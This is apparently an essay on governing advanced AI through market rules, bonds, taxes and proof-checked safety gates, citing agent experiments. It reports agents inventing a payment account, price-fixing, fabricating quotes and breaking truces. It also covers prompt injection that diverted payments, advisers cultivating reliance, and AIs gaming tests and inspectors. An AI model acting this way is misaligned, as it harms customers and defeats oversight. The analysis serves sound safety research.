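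Insurers survive because most of their customers do not suffer a loss at the same time. If an insurer covers 1,000 AI systems, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a claim in a year, it can expect about ten claims a year. If all 1,000 systems share a flaw, every policy may lead to a claim in the same week, and the insurer will go bankrupt. A government could cover the losses the insurer cannot pay, but it would then have to charge companies for the risk, or they would again have too little reason to reduce it.

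No insurer can compensate people for extinction or a permanent loss of control. Regulators could instead fine companies for near misses. If one in 100 near misses would have become a disaster costing 100 billion, a fine of 1 billion for each near miss charges the company for the average damage, and a company worth 5 billion can pay it. Such fines give companies a reason to hide near misses, so the fine for concealment has to be much larger. Fining near misses also gives no protection if the first failure is fatal.

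### Why the safer system can lose its customers

Safety checks use computing power and delay answers, so Tomašev and colleagues warn that safer agents may lose business to agents that skip the checks. Economists call this adverse selection. The classic example is George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which only the sellers know which cars are bad.

Suppose a job is worth 130 to a customer if it goes well. An unsafe system does it for 100, but its mistakes cost the customer 25 on average. A safe system does it for 110 and avoids those mistakes. The customer would gain 20 from the safe system and 5 from the unsafe one, but both come with the same promises, so the customer takes the cheaper offer. Choosing a seller that charges 110 doesn't help, because the unsafe seller can charge 110 too. Safe sellers then have to drop their safety checks or leave the market.

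AI buyers may make this worse by rewarding speed. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which assistant agents bought restaurant meals or hired contractors for customers, and other agents acted for the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The assistants had to search, ask questions, weigh offers and pay, and a purchase satisfied a customer only if it included every item and feature on the customer's list. When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. All the models did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results did not help. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

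The assistants also took the first offer they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a seller a 10 to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, a seller that paused to run a safety check would usually lose the sale, even if it charged the same price as its rivals. The models date from 2025, and later ones may be more likely to wait and compare offers. The market could also remove the reward for speed by collecting offers for a fixed time and showing them all together.

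People may not notice that their agent is worse than someone else's. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which 69 employees each received 100 dollars and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained for a week without consulting them. In the one run whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for comparison. In two of the four runs, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

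For the same item, Opus sellers got 2.68 dollars more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid 2.45 dollars less. These differences are large given the median price of 12 dollars. One broken bicycle sold for 65 dollars through Opus and 38 through Haiku. Yet people rated the deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 was even-handed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the Haiku results. The participants were volunteers from a single company, and the trial measured bargaining skill, not safety, but a missing safety check is much harder to spot than a bad price.

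Tomašev and colleagues hope that certificates will let safe systems charge more. In the example, if the test is perfect and certification adds 5 to the safe seller's price, the customer pays 115 and still gains 15. Suppose instead that half the applicants are unsafe, and the test passes every safe system and 40 per cent of the unsafe ones. About 71 per cent of certified systems are then safe, and the customer's average gain falls to about 8. If the test passes 80 per cent of the unsafe systems, the average gain falls to about 4, and the customer gains more by buying the cheap, uncertified system. A superintelligence that recognises the test could bring about this second case.

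Sellers can also lie about their credentials. When Bansal and colleagues added false claims of awards and official approval to business descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more money to the businesses that made them. A buyer's agent could detect forged certificates by checking signatures against the market's directory, but this would not detect a genuine certificate from a lenient inspector. Tomašev and colleagues favour licensed private auditors and insurers that compete to check compliance, but if companies choose their own auditors, they will tend to choose lenient ones. Auditors would have more reason to be strict if they had to pay for part of the damage when a system they had approved caused harm.

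Even when a safety certificate is accurate, buyers pay extra only for the safety they want. Alice's company benefits from cheap cooling, while the towns lose the water. The company might pay extra for a system that never damages its own machines, but it has no market incentive to pay extra for one that protects the towns' water. Creating that incentive requires liability, a tax or a prohibition.

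### Shopkeepers with and without rules

In the first trial in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who pressed for them, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. Claude agreed to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

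A later Anthropic post, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which weeks with losses largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made the agent research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This is encouraging for market rules because the procedure improved the agent's conduct without retraining the model.

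Adding a supervisor worked less well. Anthropic put a second agent in charge of the shopkeeper as chief executive, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January delivery, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. A smart contract would have executed the deal unless somebody had written that law into its code.

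These agents mostly failed by being too obliging, but a stronger model with a profit target behaved very differently. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Andon Labs test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that the model joined in price-fixing and invented competitors' quotes when it bargained with suppliers. It broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, also avoided refunds and beat every rival in an earlier simulation, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers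 by running a vending machine business*.

Bonds suit offences like these. A customer knows when a refund has not arrived, and a supplier can ask a competitor to confirm a quote, so the chance of detection is high and a small bond would be enough to deter them. Andon Labs could test the idea cheaply by running the same competition with and without bonds. The result would be weaker evidence about a superintelligence, whose offences might leave no dissatisfied customer.

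### Brakes, taxes and limits on size

Fines and forfeited bonds come after the harm, which may be too late in a market that moves faster than people can follow. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from much of the same team, cites the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. The paper treats the agents' market as a sandbox and examines how easily trouble inside it could spread to the human economy. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, might slow the spread of a crisis without sealing the market completely, which would make it useless. No company can create that barrier alone, and the paper expects a market largely open to the human economy to emerge by default.

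Circuit breakers are market rules for emergencies. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a range of responses, from higher fees or slower access for one agent to a pause on all non-essential activity. A jump in the number of transactions or a single group's sudden accumulation of computing power could trigger them. If an error starts in one account and the number of affected accounts doubles every second, it will reach a million accounts in about 20 seconds. An automatic circuit breaker set at 1,000 accounts would act after ten seconds, before most people had read the alarm. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that present institutions rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is sufficient.

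Agents can learn to stay just below a fixed limit, as an AI might keep each theft slightly smaller than the cost of a response. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose keeping some limits secret and changing them. SuperMind might still work out the limits by looking at which earlier trades caused a pause. It could also trigger a pause on purpose to stop a rival from delivering on time.

Taxes suit side effects that are frequent and individually small. In one of the paper's examples, agents share a database, and each useless addition makes searches slower and less accurate. An agent that adds text 95 per cent redundant with existing entries would pay a high fee, and one that adds new, verifiable information would pay little. Small charges on each message could also discourage agents from spamming one another. If an agent has to send a million offers to earn 10 dollars, it loses money once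 each offer costs more than a thousandth of a cent. At that rate, an agent that sends 1,000 offers pays one cent.

In the river example, suppose each unit of diverted water costs the towns 3 and saves SuperMind 2. A tax of 3 per unit stops the diversion. If each unit saves SuperMind 5, it will pay the tax and take the water, and the towns will receive nothing unless the government passes the money on. People who would not sell their drinking water at any price need a prohibition instead of a tax.

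Tomašev and colleagues would also prevent any agent, owner or group from gaining too large a share of power or computing resources, because a dominant group could resist every other penalty. Enforcing this limit depends on the directory, since a company might spread its holdings among 50 owners that look independent. Bonds work against this aim because they favour companies that can afford them. Small companies could respond by guaranteeing one another's bonds, which would also give them a reason to watch one another.

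### When the court is less capable than the parties

In the bond formula, p is the probability that an offence is both noticed and punished by the court. If half of all offences are noticed and the court correctly punishes 40 per cent of those, p is 20 per cent and the bond is 200 million. If SuperMind argues so well that the court punishes only 10 per cent of the noticed offences, p falls to 5 per cent and the bond rises to 950 million.

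The court may also punish the innocent. Let f be the chance that an honest company wrongly loses its bond. Honesty then costs fB on average, so the bond deters only if (1 − p)g − pB ≤ −fB, which gives

B ≥ g(1 − p)/(p − f).

With p at 20 per cent and f at 5 per cent, the bond rises from 200 million to about 267 million. If f equals p, no bond is large enough, because an honest company is as likely to lose its money as a dishonest one. If a court cannot follow the evidence, f could come close to p, because verdicts would depend mainly on which side has the more persuasive AI.

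An AI judge as capable as the parties might be able to follow the evidence, but people would then have to trust the judge. Tomašev and colleagues want AI judges to be strictly tested and protected against manipulation. In the Magentic Marketplace experiments, instructions hidden in a business description often led the weaker models to send every payment to the business that had planted them. A party to a dispute could hide instructions for the judge in its evidence in the same way. The indulgent chief executive in Anthropic's shop is a reason to use a judge from a developer that built neither party. If only three or four companies can build a superintelligence, there may be no neutral developer to supply the judge in a large dispute.

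The parties can also write contracts that are easier for the court to judge. The court can check a term that sets the water level at the towns' intake with only a gauge that the towns control. For other terms, the law could place the burden of proof on the more capable party, so that SuperMind would lose unless it could show compliance in a form that human experts or a simple program could check. Under that rule, some honest work would go unpaid because nobody could explain it well enough. The court could also hold the bond until slow damage had time to appear, but holding 200 million for five years at 5 per cent interest costs about 55 million.

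Whoever controls the directory, the escrow accounts and the judges can exclude any company and take its bond. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take control of these systems. A harmless version of this happened in Anthropic's shop while staff were voting on a name for the new chief executive. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had backed a particular name, and the shopkeeper believed it. It then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to run the business. Because the people running the trial still controlled the shop, they were able to overrule the shopkeeper and install the agent they had chosen.

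## How humans keep ownership and political power

Anthropic's staff could overrule the shopkeeper because they controlled the shop and understood what had gone wrong. People could lose both that control and that understanding without any AI breaking a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how ordinary decisions by firms, voters and governments might lead to this. The careers charity 80,000 Hours notes, in a piece also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, that it could happen even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking power.

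### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why firms, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well today. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

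Firms adopt AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and those that refuse lose business to competitors. Most people get their spending money from wages, so as wages shrink, firms earn less from making what people want and more from supplying one another. Alice's company might once have hired engineers from the towns and sold its services there, which gave the towns a way to hurt it. If it instead buys from and sells to AI-run firms, a boycott by the towns costs it almost nothing.

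Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A general strike is a crisis for a government that gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages, but one that gets 95% from AI companies can wait until the strikers give up. Some oil-rich states already raise little money from their citizens, and their rulers can often ignore those citizens. Norway is an encouraging exception, perhaps because it was a settled democracy before it found oil.

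Culture has also depended on people. Customs and beliefs could spread only through human minds, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI systems can write, recommend and discuss ideas without people, so a story could spread because it holds attention or helps a business, regardless of its effect on the audience. Voters would then form their political preferences largely from material that no person had chosen.

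Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Wealthy AI-run firms can pay for lobbying and media, and the resulting laws and attitudes favour further automation. Redistribution helps people pay their bills, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it shifts the burden to the state, which would have to keep serving people when it needed them least.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their influence declines, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. By that standard, low election turnout is a warning sign, while an election whose winner cannot change anything is much closer to permanent disempowerment.

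This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has observed the whole process. Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies treat them generously because they vote. But workers have a reason to support pensioners, since they expect to grow old themselves, and AI-run firms would not have that reason to support humans.

### Votes, shares and loyal advisers

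One reply is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. This reply is strong if AI systems obey the law and accept correction. If voters pass a law to protect the river, SuperMind follows it. People would lose control only if something failed earlier in the process, for instance if voters never heard about the diversion or their representatives no longer needed their support.

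*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a failure in which institutions come to regard human deliberation as a wasteful delay and hand more decisions to AI. People then lose practice at questioning those decisions, which makes their deliberation look even less useful. The paper concludes that people eventually find it impossible to contest anything. That seems too strong, because a parliament that has forgotten how to run a water system can still order somebody to restore the flow, provided it knows that the flow has stopped and that an alternative exists.

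Loyal AI advisers could supply that knowledge. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with competition. The towns might employ one to read SuperMind's plans, explain the threat and negotiate with the company.

Loyalty to individuals still does not solve the collective problem. If Alice's rivals have stopped reviewing their AIs' decisions, her adviser may correctly tell her that she will lose the company unless she stops too. Every owner could receive the same good advice and end up with less control than any of them wanted. The advisers might instead arrange a rule that binds all the companies. They would find the terms easily, but people would still need a government willing to enforce the rule.

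*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios that assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people would keep many of their jobs and much of their bargaining power. This possibility weakens those scenarios as forecasts, but a stall would help people little in a world that already contains several superintelligences.

### Living from capital instead of wages

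People who can't earn wages could live from what they own. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann include this idea in a broader case for voluntary exchange in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper hosted on Google's research site. They regard civilisation as an existing superintelligence, made up of people, institutions and software that make requests of one another. Both sides of a voluntary deal expect to gain, so such deals tend, imperfectly, to improve some lives without making others worse. They would strengthen this process, using secure computing to enforce its rules, instead of trying to write perfect goals for one dominant AI.

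The process serves people only while they have something to exchange. Once machines outcompete human skills, people will have only their capital, which should earn very high returns in a fast-growing economy. Peterson and colleagues therefore revive "Inheritance Day", an idea Drexler published in 1986. Everyone alive on a chosen day would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources of space. Most of each share would stay in trust and reach its owner gradually, since few people have experience managing capital.

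Because the plan takes nothing from present owners, it might meet less opposition than redistribution. Peterson and colleagues also point to Poland's privatisation of state companies, in which 27 million people received vouchers in investment funds. They admit that nobody has worked out what an equal share of space would be. Nobody can buy food with a claim to an asteroid until somebody wants to use the asteroid, and if the AIs that can reach it ignore the claim, the claim is worthless. People born after the chosen day would depend on gifts and bequests.

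Voluntary exchange also doesn't protect outsiders harmed by a deal. Alice's company could divert the river without the towns' consent unless the towns owned the water.

The present ownership of capital is a poor starting point for a society that lives on income from it. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) describes share ownership as highly concentrated. In its model, the paper assumes that only 45 per cent of the net gains from automation reach a country's households through the capital they own. The rest may stay inside firms or go to managers, suppliers and foreign investors.

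### How a 1 per cent holding catches up

Even if people start with almost everything, their share can shrink. Let AI-run entities own 1 per cent of all capital and people 99 per cent, and let both earn 20 per cent a year. The AI-run entities reinvest the whole return. People consume five points of theirs and reinvest fifteen. The two holdings are equal after n years, when

1.20ⁿ = 99 × 1.15ⁿ, or n = ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.15) ≈ 108.

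After another 108 years, the AI-run entities own 99 per cent. This happens without theft, and people are never poor. By the year the holdings are equal, the capital that humans own has grown about 3.6 million-fold, which is impossible for an economy on one planet. The example is therefore no guide to absolute wealth, but the shares would shift in the same way at any scale.

How quickly the AI-run entities catch up with people's holdings depends on how much of their return people consume. Peterson and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's scenario in which the economy doubles within weeks. If capital doubled every month and people still consumed a quarter of their return, the holdings would be equal in less than three years. But people that rich could live well on far less. If they consumed a thousandth of their return, at the original 20 per cent rate of return, the AI-run entities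 would need more than 27,000 years to catch up.

Averages hide a widening wealth gap between people. If capital returns 20 per cent a year, someone with 600,000 dollars who spends 30,000 a year still sees her wealth grow by 15 per cent. Someone with 150,000 dollars who spends the same amount uses up the whole return, so his wealth never grows.

Taxes can change the result, depending on who pays and what happens to the money:

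| Rule | AI-run capital grows by | Human capital grows by | Holdings equal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 20% | 15% | 108 years |
| 10% tax on AI-run returns, which people spend | 18% | 15% | 178 years |
| 25% tax on AI-run returns, which people spend | 15% | 15% | never |
| 25% tax on all returns, spent on extra public services | 15% | 10% | 103 years |
| 25% tax on all returns, paid to people, who save it | 15% | slightly over 15% | never |

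In the fourth row, an equal tax on everyone slightly speeds up the change, because people still consume five points out of a smaller return. They could avoid this by using the public services in place of things they used to buy.

To hold the shares steady, the tax rate on AI-run returns has to equal the fraction of their own return that people consume, here 5/20, or 25 per cent. If returns fell to 10 per cent and people still consumed five points, the rate would have to be 50 per cent. Evasion also raises the required rate. If AI-run entities hid half their returns, a 25 per cent tax would only delay equality between their holdings and people's to about 214 years.

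Superintelligences may find it easy to hide profits. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) reports the concern that companies escape corporate income tax by moving profits and intellectual property elsewhere. It points to alternatives such as levies on activity or on economic rents, meaning profits above what is needed to keep an investment in use. Taxing AI services directly, for instance by the amount of text a model processes, may not work for long. In the economic model used in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), AI software's share of output eventually falls towards zero because other inputs, such as hardware, become the bottleneck.

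The same paper compares taxing capital with giving everyone capital to own. If a government took nearly all capital income and shared it equally, people would have about the same incomes as if they owned equal amounts of capital. But the original owners would still hold the capital, so they could choose what to build and whom to put in charge, while everyone else depended on the next budget. Voting shares are therefore better for keeping human control than equally large payments. A publicly held fund is a possible compromise, but it gives the votes to whoever runs the fund.

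Kulveit and colleagues mention limits on AI ownership as one possible measure. A ban would formally set the AIs' share to zero, but a foundation whose human trustees approve everything an AI manager proposes could still reinvest its full 20 per cent. A family that owned 1 per cent of all capital and lived on other income could do the same, and would own half after 108 years. A ban would therefore need rules about who really makes the decisions, and a tax would still be needed to prevent extreme concentration of ownership among humans. A ban would also deny AIs the property that Salib and Goldstein want them to have as a reason to keep the peace.

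### When prices and transfers deliver a chosen distribution

The second welfare theorem gives economists a classical reason to hope that society can choose a fair distribution and leave the rest to markets. An allocation is Pareto-efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. According to the theorem, under certain conditions, a government can reach any such allocation by redistributing wealth once and then letting people trade.

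In a small example, the towns own 100 units of water and Alice's company owns 100 units of electricity. Each side spends half its money on each good. At a price of 1 for both goods, each side has 100 to spend and ends up with 50 units of each. If society wants the towns to have 60 of each, it can transfer 20 in money from the company to the towns, without the government having to decide who should use which pump. The towns then have 120 to spend and buy 60 of each, the company buys 40 of each, and nothing is left over.

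The theorem requires preferences and production to be convex. Roughly, this means that people like mixtures of goods at least as much as extremes, and that producing on a larger scale brings no advantage. AI already fits the second condition poorly, because a model costs a lot to develop and very little to copy.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks what else has to hold in a "superintelligent economy". In such an economy, at least one AI outperforms the governing institutions by more than a chosen factor at some kind of checking or enforcement task, within the time the institutions have to respond. For example, if the factor is 2 and regulators can check 1,000 contracts a day for fraud, an AI that can check more than 2,000 a day meets the test. Because one kind of task is enough, an economy could qualify long before any AI surpassed people at nearly everything. It could also stop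 qualifying if its institutions improved.

Perrier proves that the standard method can certify a chosen distribution only if seven conditions hold:

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Suitable prices exist | the savings from large scale make one giant producer the cheapest |
| The rules fix whose welfare counts | a court starts to count AI systems halfway through |
| The law protects rights that money cannot replace | people receive cash but lose their say over the river |
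| There is a stable rule for which of an AI's preferences count | the AI wants different things in different settings |
| Nobody manipulates preferences between the transfer and the trade | an AI persuades people to want something else |
| Self-modification and copying are irrelevant, priced or governed | an AI multiplies its claims by copying itself |
| Institutions can verify the result | a different outcome passes every check |

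Manipulation could hurt the towns in this example without any theft. After they receive their 20, SuperMind might persuade their residents to spend 80 per cent of their money on electricity. At the old prices, the towns would want 96 units and the company 40, but only 100 exist. The price of electricity would then rise and that of water would fall, making the towns poorer because they own water, even though every purchase was voluntary. Perrier does not count people's own learning or public information as manipulation, so a regulator would have to tell persuasion from education.

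When a fund pays every recipient equally, an AI could increase its share by copying itself. If a fund serves a million residents and one AI, the residents get almost all of the money, but their share falls to about a tenth if the AI makes nine million copies of itself and each copy counts as a recipient. The rules have to define what counts as the same AI before the copying starts.

Verification is probably the hardest condition to meet. Officials see meter readings, payments and contracts, but two different outcomes could produce the same records. For example, the records might show that the towns received 60 units of water when an unmeasured contaminant has made half of it undrinkable. Perrier requires any outcome that appears to comply to be either as good as real compliance or detectable as a breach. A superintelligence that can outperform the inspectors is the party most able to break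 this condition.

Perrier's seven conditions are necessary for the standard proof, but nobody has shown that they are sufficient. The result doesn't rule out other ways of using prices, but it undermines the idea that a large enough payment can compensate people for anything. If people value their right to stop an AI in a way that no quantity of goods can replace, the law has to protect that right directly.

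### What an owner can judge by results

Alice can judge a result that arrives soon and affects something she knows. Even if she doesn't understand the data centre's cooling system, she can see whether the taps run, the bills fall and the centre opens on time. She can also compare SuperMind's forecasts with what happened.

Past results are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. An AI manager might add two percentage points to a company's yearly return by accepting a 1 per cent annual chance of ruin. After 20 years, 82 per cent of companies run this way would have avoided ruin and earned higher returns than their careful rivals. Their owners would have to learn about the hidden risk from someone who could follow the details.

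Alice must also trust Bob's choice of which plans to show her. If he picks three plans out of 10,000 and she chooses one of them, he has made most of the decision. Even if Bob is honest, he has to guess which of the other 9,997 she might have preferred. Reviewers from another company can search for a better plan that he left out, though she may need their help to understand why it is better.

*What Success Might Look Like* acknowledges that results are sometimes harder to judge than to produce, so people have to work with the AI to divide the problem into parts they can assess. The essay also says that AI controls most of the information people receive about the outside world, so independent evidence is valuable even when it is crude. For example, a resident who reads a water gauge learns very little about the data centre, but she gets that information without SuperMind selecting it for her.

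### The cost of waiting for approval

An owner who insists on understanding each change may fall behind. Suppose two companies each have an AI that finds one improvement a day, and each improvement cuts costs by 1 per cent. The first company adopts every improvement at once, while the second can adopt only one a week because its owner studies each proposal. After ten weeks, the first has made 70 improvements and the second 10, so the second company's costs are about 83 per cent higher.

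The owner could instead approve the week's seven improvements together. Her company would then never be more than a week behind, and its costs would be at most about 7 per cent higher. Delay raises costs much less than a limit on the number of changes does. But she would have only a seventh of the time for each improvement, and she would be more tempted to approve the whole batch unread.

This pressure may start long before companies run without people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents alone. If those teams outcompete other workers by being more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, then even while a person still signs every document, important parts of the economy could move away from what people want.

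The law could require human approval for certain decisions at every company, so that no company gained an advantage by skipping it. This works best when few decisions need approval. If Alice must review 200 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, but with five she has more than an hour and a half. The requirement is best suited to decisions that are hard to undo, such as diverting a river or giving an AI control of a new factory. SuperMind might split one large decision into many small ones that don't need approval, so the requirement would have to apply to their combined effect.

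A signature doesn't show that anyone has thought about the decision. In *What Success Might Look Like*, Alice could neglect her job for a long time without visible harm, but the system would eventually fail if everyone did the same. The essay relies on the international institution to police companies that stop trying to understand their AIs. It also relies on the AIs to object. Bob, for example, might file a complaint if Alice ignored his demonstrations. An inspector could test owners more directly by asking them to explain a recent decision, or by planting a bad proposal to see whether they reject it.

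Independent advisers would help people use those decision points well, but advice can itself become a source of power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person who follows an AI's advice more often the more she uses it. The AI earns a reward whenever she approves of its answer. If it gives enough weight to future approval, its best strategy is to encourage her to rely on it. In one example, the best strategy includes encouraging reliance when sessions last 16 rounds, but not when they last 15.

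In a simpler example, an adviser that encourages reliance loses 14.5 points of approval in the first round and gains 1 point in each later round. After 15 rounds it has recovered only 14 points, but one more round brings the total to 15 and leaves it with a net gain. An adviser could therefore pass a test with short sessions and behave quite differently over a long relationship.

Oberman finds that clearing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, and that an outside cap on its influence limits the harm. Neither measure restores what the person has already lost. A town could make up for the adviser's lost memory by keeping its own written records and giving them to a fresh adviser each month.

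Slower markets reduce the pressure on owners to delegate decisions. If companies could trade water rights only at a monthly auction, owners would have time to consider their bids, and the towns and their advisers would have time to object. Unlike mandatory decision points, which make each company pause while the market keeps moving, a monthly auction pauses the whole market. However, useful changes would also have to wait, and people could die as a result if the market were for medicines or emergency power.

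Countries that kept fast markets would grow faster than those that slowed them. If the fast countries grew by 20 per cent a year and the slow ones by 15, slow countries that began with 99 per cent of the world's capital would keep their lead for about 108 years. If they began with half, the fast countries would have twice as much capital as the slow ones after about 16 years. An agreement to slow markets therefore needs nearly all the large economies to join from the start, or a tariff high enough to cancel the advantage of staying outside.

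## Proving an action safe before it is carried out

Human approval slows a company down because people need time to understand each proposal. A program can check a mathematical proof much faster, and the check doesn't depend on understanding the proposal or trusting whoever made it. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using such checks to control AI systems far more capable than people. The AI would attach to each action a proof that the action obeys rules set by people. A small trusted program would check the proof, and equipment such as the controller on a river's sluice gates would carry out the action only if the proof was correct.

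Tegmark and Omohundro would install such checks at many points. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. The design software, the processors that run it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the terrorists would have to get past every check.

The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the late 1990s. Without it, anyone who wanted to run a stranger's program safely had to trust the stranger or analyse the program. Under Necula's method, the stranger supplied a proof that the program obeyed a stated rule, such as never reading memory that belonged to other programs, and the recipient's computer checked the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro think the method can now cover far more than such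 simple rules, because AI can discover proofs too complex for people to create.

### A purchasing agent with three rules

Suppose SuperMind buys equipment for Alice's data centre through a gate, a program that alone holds the company's payment password. SuperMind may not exceed the budget, pay an unregistered account or order anything on a controlled list. The gate keeps a record of everything these rules refer to, which makes up the state:

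| In the gate's records | Current value |
|---|---|
| Budget for the year | 1,000,000 |
| Already spent or committed | 940,000 |
| Registered accounts | 312 suppliers |
| Controlled list | 85 items, such as explosives |

An order names an item, a quantity, a price, a delivery charge and an account. It has to satisfy these conditions:

```
spent + quantity * price + delivery <= budget
account is in registered_accounts
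item is not in controlled_list
quantity >= 1, price >= 0, delivery >= 0
```

The last line prevents the kind of error that the bank machine allowed. Without it, SuperMind could order minus 100 pumps, which would lower the recorded spending and let it spend more on something else.

SuperMind now wants 200 pumps at 250 each from a registered supplier. The supplier charges up to 4,000 for delivery but will not say exactly how much until later. SuperMind therefore has to prove that the order stays within the budget for every possible delivery charge d:

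1. d ≤ 4,000, from the supplier's terms.
2. 990,000 + d ≤ 994,000, adding 990,000 to both sides.
3. 994,000 ≤ 1,000,000, by arithmetic.
4. 990,000 + d ≤ 1,000,000, from lines 2 and 3.

The 990,000 is the 940,000 already committed plus 50,000 for the pumps. The rest of the proof cites the supplier's entry in the register and checks the pumps against each of the 85 controlled items. The gate then places the order and records 994,000 as committed until the invoice arrives.

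Spending starts the year within the budget, and the gate accepts only orders that keep it there, so no sequence of accepted orders can exceed the budget. SuperMind therefore doesn't have to prove anything about its plans for the rest of the year.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) works out a design of this kind in detail. The gate writes the statement to be proved, because an AI that could choose the statement might submit a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as 2 + 2 = 4. The gate also carries out one operation at a time and rejects any proof based on a reading taken before the AI's last action. Otherwise, with 60,000 left in the budget, SuperMind could get two orders of 54,000 each accepted by proving that each one fits within the same balance.

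SuperMind must also be unable to edit the budget, the register or the list. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a second layer of checks on changes to the rules, which might, for example, require a vote. This layer would let people keep the power to redirect the system.

The order for the pumps satisfies every rule, since it is within the company's budget, pays a registered supplier and includes nothing on the list of banned items. Yet if SuperMind uses the pumps to divert the river, the towns will lose their drinking water. Alice could add pumps to the list, but SuperMind might then hire a contractor who already owns some. A rule about the towns' water would address the harm directly, but to apply it the gate would need a description of how pumps affect a river, and its records contain only prices, items and accounts.

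### Why a simple program can judge a stronger one

A program can check the proof about the budget using only a list of permitted steps, without knowing why SuperMind needs pumps. It confirms that each line is an agreed premise or follows from earlier lines by one of those steps, and that the last line is the required statement.

Finding a proof may be far harder than checking it. Suppose there are 100 possible steps at each line and only one sequence of 20 steps works. A blind search could have to try 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, sequences, while the checker reads only 20 lines. Skilled provers reduce the search by dividing the problem. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that two short searches take exponentially less work than one long one. A proof that requires 40 yes-or-no choices has about 1.1 trillion candidates, but splitting it into two independent halves of 20 choices leaves only about 2.1 million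 to try.

The checker can stay the same as the prover improves. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that is 300 lines of Python, short enough for several people to read and look for mistakes. It can check proofs from across mainstream mathematics in time proportional to their length. The towns could also run their own checker on SuperMind's proofs instead of relying on Alice's.

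Unlike a court or an AI judge, a proof checker cannot be talked round, because eloquence is not one of its permitted steps.

A valid proof can still reach a false conclusion if its premises are contradictory or false. Suppose the supplier's terms limit the delivery charge to 4,000, while another entry in the gate's records sets a minimum of 5,000. No charge satisfies both, so any claim about "every possible charge" is true because there are no counterexamples, and SuperMind could prove that an order for any number of pumps stays within the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues prevent this by also requiring a proof that the description allows at least one outcome. This catches contradictions, but not premises that are merely false.

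Tegmark and Omohundro make a stronger claim, that proof is the only path to controllable AI. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a hostile superintelligence may find out how. If the system is described precisely, it is true that a violation must be possible when no proof exists. But the only proof might be a list of cases too long for any computer to read, so failing to find a proof does not show that a system is unsafe.

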